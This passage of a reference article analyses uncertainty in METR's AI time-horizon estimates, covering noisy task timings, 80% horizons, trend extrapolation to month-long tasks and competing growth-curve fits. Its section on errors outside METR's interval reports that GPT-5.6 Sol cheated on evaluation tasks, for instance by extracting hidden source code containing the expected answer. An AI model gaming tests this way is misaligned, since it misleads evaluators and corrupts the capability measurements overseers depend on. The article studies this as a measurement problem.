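Barry concludes that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose the factor of two for the choice of tasks and the 0–60% range for noise are both 95% ranges, and the curves differ by a factor of 1.15 after the correction. The choice of tasks then accounts for about 70% of the variance, noise in the task lengths for 30% and the curve for 1%.

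But these shares describe only the spread of possible values, and the published figure is probably too high. If the 36% correction is right, noise in the task lengths raises the estimate by 0.65 doublings, which is more than the standard deviation of 0.51 from the choice of tasks. An interval extending a factor of two each way would then contain the true value about 75% of the time instead of 95%. The drop in coverage is probably smaller for Opus 4.6, whose interval is wider than usual, especially on the upper side. More tasks of the same kind would not remove this bias, so METR also needs better timings.

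Barry points out that his alternative results mostly fall inside METR's intervals, which is reassuring about the published figure. The intervals still don't account for these errors, because their width comes from the choice of tasks. An interval that also allowed for errors in the curve and the task lengths would be wider and centred on a lower value.

### The 80% horizon

The choice of statistical model matters far more for the 80% horizon. In the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argued that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high. His argument depends on the difference between two meanings of "80% success". A system's typical horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. Its marginal horizon is the length at which it would solve 80% of randomly drawn tasks of that length.

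Suppose easy, average and hard tasks of a certain length are equally common, and a system solves them 99%, 80% and 17% of the time. That length is the system's typical 80% horizon, but its average success rate there is only 65%, so its marginal 80% horizon is shorter. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the extra successes on easy tasks balance the extra failures on hard ones, as with success rates of 95%, 50% and 5%. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original estimate was about 15 minutes.

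Moss had assumed that METR was reporting typical horizons. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every task near a given length, including the hard ones, so its figure is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's figure was quite marginal either. For the most recent system in Moss's data at the time, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's figures were around 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal horizon, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

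Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. He thought his results differed from Moss's mainly because of tasks without human timings. Moss's model treats errors in experts' estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry based his horizons on tasks with timings. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap, and said that 80% results depend heavily on assumptions made before seeing the data.

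For roughly the same system and the same definition, three analyses give about 5, 42 and 84 minutes, a range of about four doublings. Another difficulty, which Kwa describes in his note on limitations, is that METR's curve has only two constants, so it cannot fit the upper and lower ends of the success rate separately. If a system improves on very long tasks, its curve can become shallower, which lowers its 80% horizon. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but wrote that METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra constants.

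### What a success curve cannot show

Differences between tasks of the same length also undermine a popular explanation of the curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI system might fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. Later fits suggested that the failure rate instead declines as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this in 2026. Zhao shows that the curve cannot support the conclusion that the failure rate declines.

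Suppose that at every length, a system fails half of the tasks at a rate of 1.0 per hour and the other half at 0.1 per hour. Its average success rate is 64% at one hour, 34% at four hours and 22% at eight. An analyst who sees only these averages would calculate a failure rate of 0.45 per hour during the first hour and 0.11 between four and eight hours. The calculated rate falls because the difficult tasks contribute few successes at longer lengths, even though the rate within each task is constant.

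Zhao's general result assumes that the failure rate within a task is proportional to *t*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The rate rises during the task if *k* is above 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. If difficulty varies enough between tasks, any *k* of at least *β* can produce a logistic curve with slope *β*. Opus 4.6 has a *β* of about 0.6, so rising, constant and moderately falling rates all fit its curve, and measuring the curve better could not show which is correct.

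Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long, so the curve for two successes is the single-attempt curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the failure rate rises during each task, the shift is smaller.

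In METR's public data, none of Zhao's main estimates supports a falling rate. In the current suite, 9 of the 10 leading systems had a shift significantly below one doubling when Zhao used every pair of attempts. With only human-timed tasks, none did. The answer to a structural question thus depends on how METR measured the task lengths. It also depends on assumptions the data cannot check, such as that a long task behaves like a short task that continues for longer. (AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and Zhao checked the results.)

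The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes comes from the height of the curve, so it stays the same whatever causes the curve's shape. The cause does matter to anyone who uses that shape to predict success on tasks longer than any in the suite.

### Errors outside METR's interval

METR's interval omits the uncertainty from several choices that are the same in every bootstrap sample. One is the use of the geometric mean to average people's times. If one person takes an hour over a task and another takes four, their geometric mean is 2 hours and their arithmetic mean is 2.5. Kwa estimates that using arithmetic means would lengthen METR's task times by about 25% on average. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen them further, while timing the best engineers would shorten them. A change that scales every task time by the same factor would not change the growth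 rate, as in the earlier example of timings that were all 25% too long.

The type of work makes a much larger difference. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings, so the interval for Opus 4.6 applies only to tasks like those in METR's suite.

The rule for scoring an attempt can also outweigh everything in the interval. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found that the system cheated more often than any other public system METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

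| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Changing only the rule, with the same attempts at the same tasks, changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Both higher estimates lie outside the interval for the standard rule. The range is so wide partly because the curve depends on the few longest tasks. If Sol's curve were as shallow as Opus 4.6's, horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours would mean success rates of 36% and 79% on 30-hour tasks.

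None of the rules gives a clean measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, since the system might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the system with work it did not do, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

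## Extrapolating METR's trend to month-long tasks

The time horizon of any one AI system is uncertain by a factor of two or more, but METR's best-known forecast depends mainly on how fast horizons have grown. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper that introduced the method, estimated horizons for 12 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 (110 minutes). They then fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, as in the example of five invented systems:

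log(horizon) = *α* + *β* × release date

The slope *β* corresponds to one doubling every 207 days, or growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days.

To get a forecast, they extended the line to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful at about that point. Their central estimate for the first system with a one-month horizon is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper is inconsistent about the range, which is mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion.)

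A month of work (167 hours) is 6.5 doublings beyond o3's time horizon of 110 minutes. At 207 days per doubling, reaching it would take until the end of 2028. The published date is later because the forecast starts from the fitted line, and o3 was well above that line (p = 0.006). A line that reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 passes through about one hour at o3's release.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

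The forecast is much more sensitive to the slope of the line than to its height, as Kwa and colleagues show with OpenAI's o1. Its horizon was 39 minutes, so a one-month horizon was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The forecast date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

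They are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because the errors in different systems' horizons are highly correlated. As with benchmark scores, an easy set of tasks raises every result, and the formula for the slope shows why such an error cancels:

*β* = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)(*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z̄*) / Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)²

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a release date, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logarithm of a horizon, and the bars mark averages. Adding the same amount to every *z*<sub>i</sub> also adds it to their average, so the slope doesn't change.

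In practice, the errors are only partly shared. If each horizon has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then for *n* systems

Var(height at the midpoint) = *σ*² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Var(slope) = *σ*² (1 − *ρ*) / Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)²

For the five invented systems, released over two years, an error of 0.5 doublings in each horizon (about a factor of two each way at 95%) gives these standard deviations:

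| Correlation between systems | Height at midpoint (doublings) | Slope (doublings a year) | Forecast two years after the data (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

A higher correlation makes the height less certain but the slope more certain, and the slope matters more for a distant forecast.

The paper reports an average correlation of 0.38 between systems' success rates on individual tasks, after allowing for task length and each system's ability. It doesn't report the correlation between errors in the horizons themselves, but if 0.38 is a fair guide, much of the error in the slope remains. Systems far apart in ability probably share less error, because GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks of a few seconds and o3's on tasks of an hour or more.

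The slope is also well determined because the data cover about 11 doublings. If the measured time horizons were accurate in 2019 but grew steadily more inflated, reaching twice the true value in 2025, the true doubling time would be 228 days instead of 207, only 10% longer.

The slope of a shorter series is more sensitive to changes in the estimates. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, its estimates fell for versions of GPT-4 and rose for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These changes made the trend line steeper, which shortened the doubling time for systems released since 2023. METR noted that the new doubling time was within the old confidence interval, but this is only weakly reassuring because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap substantially.

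Errors in human time estimates can also change the trend's slope. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, using the benchmark's time estimates. On those tasks, the horizon doubled about six times between Claude 3 Opus and o1, compared with 2.6 times on METR's own. They attribute some of the gap to the estimates for the easiest tasks. Four tasks labelled as under 15 minutes, and converted to 3.9 minutes each, typically took METR's contractors 33 minutes. The estimates for longer tasks were about right, so the error shortened the weaker systems' horizons most and made growth look faster.

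*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in how long people take on tasks affects the estimated doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote nearly all of the code for the analysis. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, shifting the forecast by about eight months at 207 days per doubling. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

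### The sensitivity chart

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much each of several sources of error affects the forecast date. For each row of their chart, they perturbed the data 10,000 times and recorded when the new trend line reached 167 hours. Each box shows the middle half of the dates, and the whiskers extend to the 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Row | What changes | Main kind of error |
|---|---|---|
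| Tasks | Which tasks are in the sample | Measurement |
| Runs | Which attempts at each task count | Measurement |
| AI systems | Which systems determine the line | Parameter |
| Weighting and regularization | Settings for fitting the success curves | Structural |
| Human timings | Each task length, by a random factor | Measurement |
| 2024–2025 trend | The period the line covers | Structural and parameter |

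The rows for tasks and runs come from resampling the 170 tasks and the roughly eight attempts each system made at each task. The 166–240 day interval comes from resampling both, with task families as an additional level.

**AI systems.** That interval does not include the uncertainty from having only 12 systems, which has its own row. The paper's trend line allows a rough estimate of this uncertainty, since it explains at least 96% of the variance in the logarithms of the horizons. With 12 points and that fit, the standard regression formula gives an uncertainty in the slope of up to 14% either way, or a doubling time of 181 to 242 days. The two intervals are nearly the same width, but they partly measure the same error, because luck in the choice of tasks causes some of the scatter around the line.

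**Weighting and regularization.** This row covers ten combinations of settings, which differ in whether they reduce the weight of large task families and in the regularization penalty, which is between 0.01 and 0.2. It tests only a small part of the possible structural error, since every combination keeps the logistic success curve and the straight trend. The range also excludes a penalty of zero, which METR switched to in March 2026 after finding its mistake.

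**Human timings.** The random factors come from the observed spread of people's times. Kwa wrote in METR's later note on limitations that this noise had minimal effect. The factors are independent from task to task, so they largely average out, but an error shared across tasks would not. He argued that even an error that grew with task length would barely affect the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the estimated task lengths were accurate for the shortest tasks but double the true values for the longest, the doubling time would change by about 8%.

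His colleague Tom Cunningham objected that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the whole factor-of-two error falls between 30 minutes and four hours, a system that seems to have gained three doublings over that range has really gained two, so the true doubling time is 50% longer than the measured one.

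If growth continues at its 2024–2025 rate, there is a 50% chance that AI systems reach a one-month horizon in late 2026 or 2027. This forecast tests the structural assumption that one growth rate fits the whole period since 2019, but it has a large parameter error. Kwa and colleagues have low confidence in it because only seven leading systems fall in the period. With the same scatter, a slope fitted to seven systems spread evenly over 15 months would be about six times as uncertain as one fitted to 12 systems spread over six years.

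With 10,000 perturbations, the share of dates beyond each whisker has a simulation error of about 0.3 percentage points, so each whisker is almost exactly where its row's assumptions imply. More perturbations would not add tasks or systems to the data. The chart also misses interactions between sources of error because it changes one source at a time.

### What the chart leaves out

According to its caption, the chart omits future changes in the trend and concerns about external validity (whether results on test tasks hold for real work), which together account for most of the uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, and the omitted sources are independent of the others, the full 80% interval is more than 2.8 years wide instead of two.

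The trend could speed up or slow down. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow it somewhat. They think training systems to act over many steps is more likely to speed it up, but such training could also have given a one-time boost that is now fading. They expect AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would make month-long horizons arrive sooner.

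Anthropic may already have seen such a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure, also quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, comes from Anthropic's version of a general capability index, not from time horizons. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

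How well METR's tasks represent real work affects both the height of the trend line and its slope. When contractors fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI systems' success on those problems was more in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for month-long work, AI systems would need 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings in time horizon to do a month of an experienced employee's work than to do a month of a contractor's. At 207 days per doubling, that adds 1.3 to 2.4 years to the forecast.

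The evidence about the slope is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but between January 2023 and May 2025 the success rate on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both messier and cleaner tasks. However, no task scored above 8, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

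Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, which suggests slower growth on real work. At one doubling every four months, the expected growth is only one doubling in that period, about the size of the error in one system's horizon. Unlike METR's trend, though, the result is a direct test on the kind of work that the forecast is meant to describe.

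### The forecast against later systems

METR later put o3's horizon at 121 minutes. Starting from that estimate, a 207-day doubling time implies a horizon of 5.4 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours that month, 2.2 times the prediction. That gap is close to the usual measurement error for one system, so it can't establish a faster trend on its own. The two measurements imply a doubling time of 115 days, but it would be 188 days if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were six hours. Correcting for noisy task lengths reduces the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, which would be only 1.4 times the prediction, provided o3 needed no correction.

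The size of the gap also depends on the starting point. Because o3 was above the trend, a prediction that starts from it assumes its lead will last. The original trend line gives about 2.6 hours for February 2026, which is less than a quarter of the measured figure, and a factor-of-two error would not explain the difference.

Trends fitted to many systems provide better evidence, and they have mostly become steeper as the window has moved forward:

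| Source | Systems released | Tasks | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Original suite | 207 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Original suite without tasks under a minute | 172 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | Original suite | 143 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | Current suite | 196 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | Current suite | 131 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | Current suite | 89 |

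METR's three figures predate the March 2026 correction, which probably lengthens the shortest doubling time by a few days. The rows share systems and tasks, so they are not independent. Analysts chose the later windows after seeing that recent systems were above the old trend line, which makes an acceleration look more certain than it is.

Some of the early acceleration may come from using task length as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Leading systems crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so their horizons could grow quickly with a modest gain in ability. This effect doesn't explain the growth from o3 to Opus 4.6, which took place entirely above 30 minutes.

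Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of one month. Systems would reach a one-month horizon in April 2028 if the doubling time is 207 days, in June 2027 if it is 131 days, and in January 2027 if it is 89 days. With so few doublings left, the height of the trend line matters more than it did in the o1 example. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is six hours, each date comes one doubling time later, the same delay that a 26% longer doubling time would cause.

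Results from newer systems have not shown which rate is right. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. Its later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

In November 2026 METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review report (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

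The update also adds much longer tasks, which are needed to test the forecast. The old suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours. A system with a one-month horizon and a success curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's would solve 74% of them, so METR would have to extrapolate the curve to find where success falls to 50%. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and errors in them could again change the trend's slope.

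## Different growth curves fitted to the same data

Moss tested METR's assumption of a straight trend in February 2026 by fitting other curves to the same results. This reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is the one whose claim about 80% horizons METR's staff disputed. Four curves matched the past results about equally well. Three give dates for a 125-year horizon that differ by up to two and a half years, and the fourth almost never reaches that horizon.

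### Estimating difficulty and ability together

METR first estimates each system's horizon, then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss estimates everything at once, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each student has an ability, and each exam question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks:

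*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*<sub>j</sub>(*A*<sub>i</sub> − *D*<sub>j</sub>)))

*A*<sub>i</sub> is the ability of system *i*, *D*<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of task *j*, and *k*<sub>j</sub> is the task's discrimination. Two more equations connect difficulty to human time *t* and ability to release date *d*:

*D*<sub>j</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> log *t*<sub>j</sub> + *u*<sub>j</sub>

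*A*<sub>i</sub> = *g*(*d*<sub>i</sub>) + *v*<sub>i</sub>

The term *u*<sub>j</sub> allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and *v*<sub>i</sub> allows systems released on the same day to differ in ability. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, so if the growth curve *g* is a straight line, horizons grow exponentially.

In Moss's results, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

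*BRIDGE* (2026) applied a similar method to several benchmarks. It also found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, although Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that statisticians designed the standard methods for. For example, an exam may have 200 students and 50 questions, while METR has 228 tasks and far fewer systems.

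Moss's Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown constant, called a prior, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the probability in the updated distribution. AI coding tools chose the priors, and Moss did not test how much the results depend on them.

### Four curves with nearly the same score

| Curve for ability | Constants | Effect on time horizons |
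|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential growth |
| Quadratic | 3 | Faster than exponential |
| Power-law | 3 | Slower or faster than exponential, depending on the exponent |
| Saturating | 4 | Growth that levels off |

Moss compared the curves with a predictive score called ELPD-LOO (expected log predictive density, leave-one-out). For each observation, it takes the probability that the fitted model would give to the actual result if that observation were missing from the data, then adds up the logarithms:

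ELPD-LOO = Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | all the other data)

If the system solved the held-out task, a model that gave success an 80% chance scores −0.22, and one that gave it a 60% chance scores −0.51. An extra constant improves the score only if it helps predict results that were not used to fit the model.

The four scores differ by at most about six points. Over 1,000 predictions, a six-point lead would mean giving the actual results a probability only 0.6% higher on average. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, was 0.067 for every curve. (Always predicting 50% would give 0.25.)

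A near-tie was likely in any case, because this score is a weak test of growth curves. If each held-out observation is one task result, as is usual, the system's other results remain in the data and largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve is used. The test therefore measures how well the model fills gaps between known results, but a forecaster needs to know how well it predicts future systems.

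Beyond the data, the curves soon separate. These are Moss's dates for the first crossing of each threshold, from data that end with GPT-5.2 in December 2025:

| Curve | One-month horizon, mean | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
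| Power-law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

Moss links the 125-year threshold to the automated coder in forecasts by a group called AI Futures.

The one-month dates are probably not comparable with METR's, which define a month as 167 working hours. On Moss's straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) and reaches one month in September 2028. Tracing the line back to December 2024 gives a horizon of 7 minutes if a month means 167 hours, but 31 minutes if it means the 720 hours of a calendar month. METR measured 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released that month, so Moss probably used calendar months. In that case, the line reaches 167 hours around December 2027, about nine months before it reaches 720.

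### Splitting the variance of the crossing date

Moss did not divide the uncertainty between the curves' shape and everything else, so the following calculation is this reference's own. It applies the law of total variance to the three curves that cross, gives each a weight of one third, and treats each curve's distribution of dates as a bell curve.

The variance within each curve follows from the width of its 95% interval, which is 3.92 standard deviations if the distribution is normal. The linear curve's interval for a one-month horizon is 14 months wide, so its standard deviation is 14/3.92 = 3.57 months and its variance is 12.8.

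| Curve | Width, one month | Standard deviation | Variance | Width, 125 years | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14 | 3.57 | 12.8 | 28 | 7.14 | 51.0 |
| Quadratic | 19 | 4.85 | 23.5 | 44 | 11.22 | 126.0 |
| Power-law | 20 | 5.10 | 26.0 | 49 | 12.50 | 156.3 |
| Average | | | 20.8 | | | 111.1 |

(Widths and standard deviations are in months.)

**Variance between the curves.** Counted in months from January 2027, the mean dates for a one-month horizon are 20, 10 and 12. Their average is 14, and they differ from it by 6, −4 and −2. The variance is

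(36 + 16 + 4)/3 = 18.7

For a 125-year horizon, counted from January 2029, the means are 42, 11 and 17. They differ from their average of 23.3 by 18.7, −12.3 and −6.3, which gives

(348.4 + 152.1 + 40.1)/3 = 180.2

**Share due to shape.**

One month: 18.7 / (18.7 + 20.8) = 47%

125 years: 180.2 / (180.2 + 111.1) = 62%

Forecasts for the one-month horizon center on March 2028, with a combined standard deviation of 6.3 months, and those for the 125-year horizon center on December 2030, with a combined standard deviation of 17.1 months. The shape of the growth curve matters more at the later threshold, much as model uncertainty grew with lead time in Hawkins and Sutton's climate projections.

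### What the split hides

The weights are a judgement, and they can change the answer completely:

| Weight on linear, quadratic and power-law | Share due to shape, one month | Share due to shape, 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 47% | 62% |
| One half, one quarter, one quarter | 53% | 68% |
| Zero, one half, one half | 4% | 6% |

The last row resembles Moss's hypothetical example of someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth but has no preference between the two accelerating curves. Structural error looks negligible to that person. Equal weights also favor acceleration, because two of the three curves accelerate and together they get two thirds of the weight.

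Whether an error counts as structural or parameter error also depends on how the analyst writes the curves. The power law becomes a straight line when its exponent is 1, so an analyst who fitted only the power law would count the difference between a straight and a bending trend as uncertainty about the exponent. The power law's wide intervals already include some of that difference. Moss found that the estimated exponent ruled out slower-than-exponential growth, but added that this holds only among power laws. The saturating curve, which does slow down, fits about as well.

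The saturating curve is left out of the calculation because a date that may never arrive has no finite average, and so no variance. It can still be included in a median. If all four curves get a weight of one quarter and the saturating one never reaches either horizon, the median date moves from March to June 2028 for a one-month horizon, and from November 2030 to about a year later for a 125-year horizon. But a quarter of the probability then lies on "never", so a 95% interval has no upper end. To cover all four curves, a forecaster can instead split the variance of the logarithm of the horizon at a fixed date.

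The bell curves are only approximate. The quadratic curve's interval for 125 years extends 17 months before its mean and 27 months after it.

Moss also treats the human time for each task as exact and warns that this makes all the intervals too narrow. If accounting for timing errors widened every interval by a quarter, the shares due to shape would fall to 37% and 51%. Korenblit, a data science student who replied to Moss's post, built a version that includes these errors. Raising the assumed error in experts' estimates by about half changed little.

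### The series back to 2019

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that Moss had used only the current task suite, whereas METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected most of the curves to fit the earlier years badly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best.

Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores came even closer together, within about three points. The longer series has a kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and no single smooth curve fits it well. Moss thinks it is reasonable to leave out the early systems. How useful their data is depends on whether the same process drove progress throughout, which is itself a structural assumption.

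A line with one break can follow the kink. Moss didn't fit one because of the computing time. Korenblit did, and found a break in early 2024, after which the line is more than seven times as steep. It predicted only slightly better than an unbroken line, a result he called "a lean, not a clear win".

The same kind of score can clearly separate models when the data are informative. Korenblit used it to compare three distributions for the scatter in people's timings, and the best beat the second-best by 67 points. In contrast, Moss also tried a growth curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from its prior.

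### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in the same month that METR's data support a levelling-off just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to 15 leading systems from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out in November 2025:

*h* = *γ* / (1 + exp(−(*δ*<sub>1</sub>*d* + *δ*<sub>2</sub>)))

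Here *h* is the 50% horizon, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. Measured in hours, a sigmoid grows fastest at its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. METR had fitted a sigmoid to its earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

Their second model explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It multiplies the ability of the base language model by the gain from training it to reason step by step, a method that OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024:

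*h* = *γ*<sub>1</sub> *b*(*d*) × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> *r*(*d*))

The base ability term *b* and the reasoning term *r* are both sigmoids, and *r* applies only to systems that use reasoning. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections nearly match those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off. Under this model, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving as the gains from old ones level off.

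Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially before the first inflection, then at a steadily falling rate, and levels off after the last. A plain product of sigmoids cannot reproduce the rise in METR's measured growth rate after 2024, but the fitted model can because it adds reasoning as an extra factor partway through.

The simple sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, much smaller than the 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons must be in minutes, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimize that error, while METR minimized errors on the log scale. An error in minutes also depends almost entirely on the newest systems. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, whereas missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a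 factor of ten is less than half a minute. Since METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, a curve that matches them to within five minutes is fitting noise.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and their own curves have more constants than METR's. They have not validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they are not offering a rigorous forecast. A later version for the ICML conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats that disclaimer and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

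### Later measurements

The simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, which later systems can test. According to figures that the forum user tdko listed in August 2025, METR put o3's horizon at 92 minutes in April and Grok 4's at 110 minutes in July. The curve's inflection fell between the two, at roughly 100 minutes, and a simple sigmoid levels off at twice its value at the inflection.

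METR had already published a higher figure before the paper appeared. *How to game the METR plot* gives METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so that result alone did not rule out the ceiling. Less than two weeks after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now estimates at 11 hours 59 minutes.

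Part of the jump comes from the switch to METR's new task suite, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the fitted ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5.2 hours. Opus 4.6 is still well above that, even at Barry's noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, and so is GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure. Together these results make the fitted ceiling very unlikely, though each has a wide interval.

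Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses the paper as his leading example of people predicting the end of a trend too early. His other examples are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise and repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power would soon level off. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to end when someone happens to analyse it.

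The later results are stronger evidence against one set of constants than against a plateau, since a sigmoid with a higher ceiling would fit them. They are also a poor test of the second model, whose forecast does not diverge from METR's exponential until July 2026. By then, leading systems were close to the limit of what METR could measure reliably.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence of shape

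METR gives its own reason for not fitting a sigmoid. It had seen no slowdown, and the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra shows how closely the two agree. If *C* is the ceiling, then at every date

sigmoid = early exponential × (1 − *h*/*C*)

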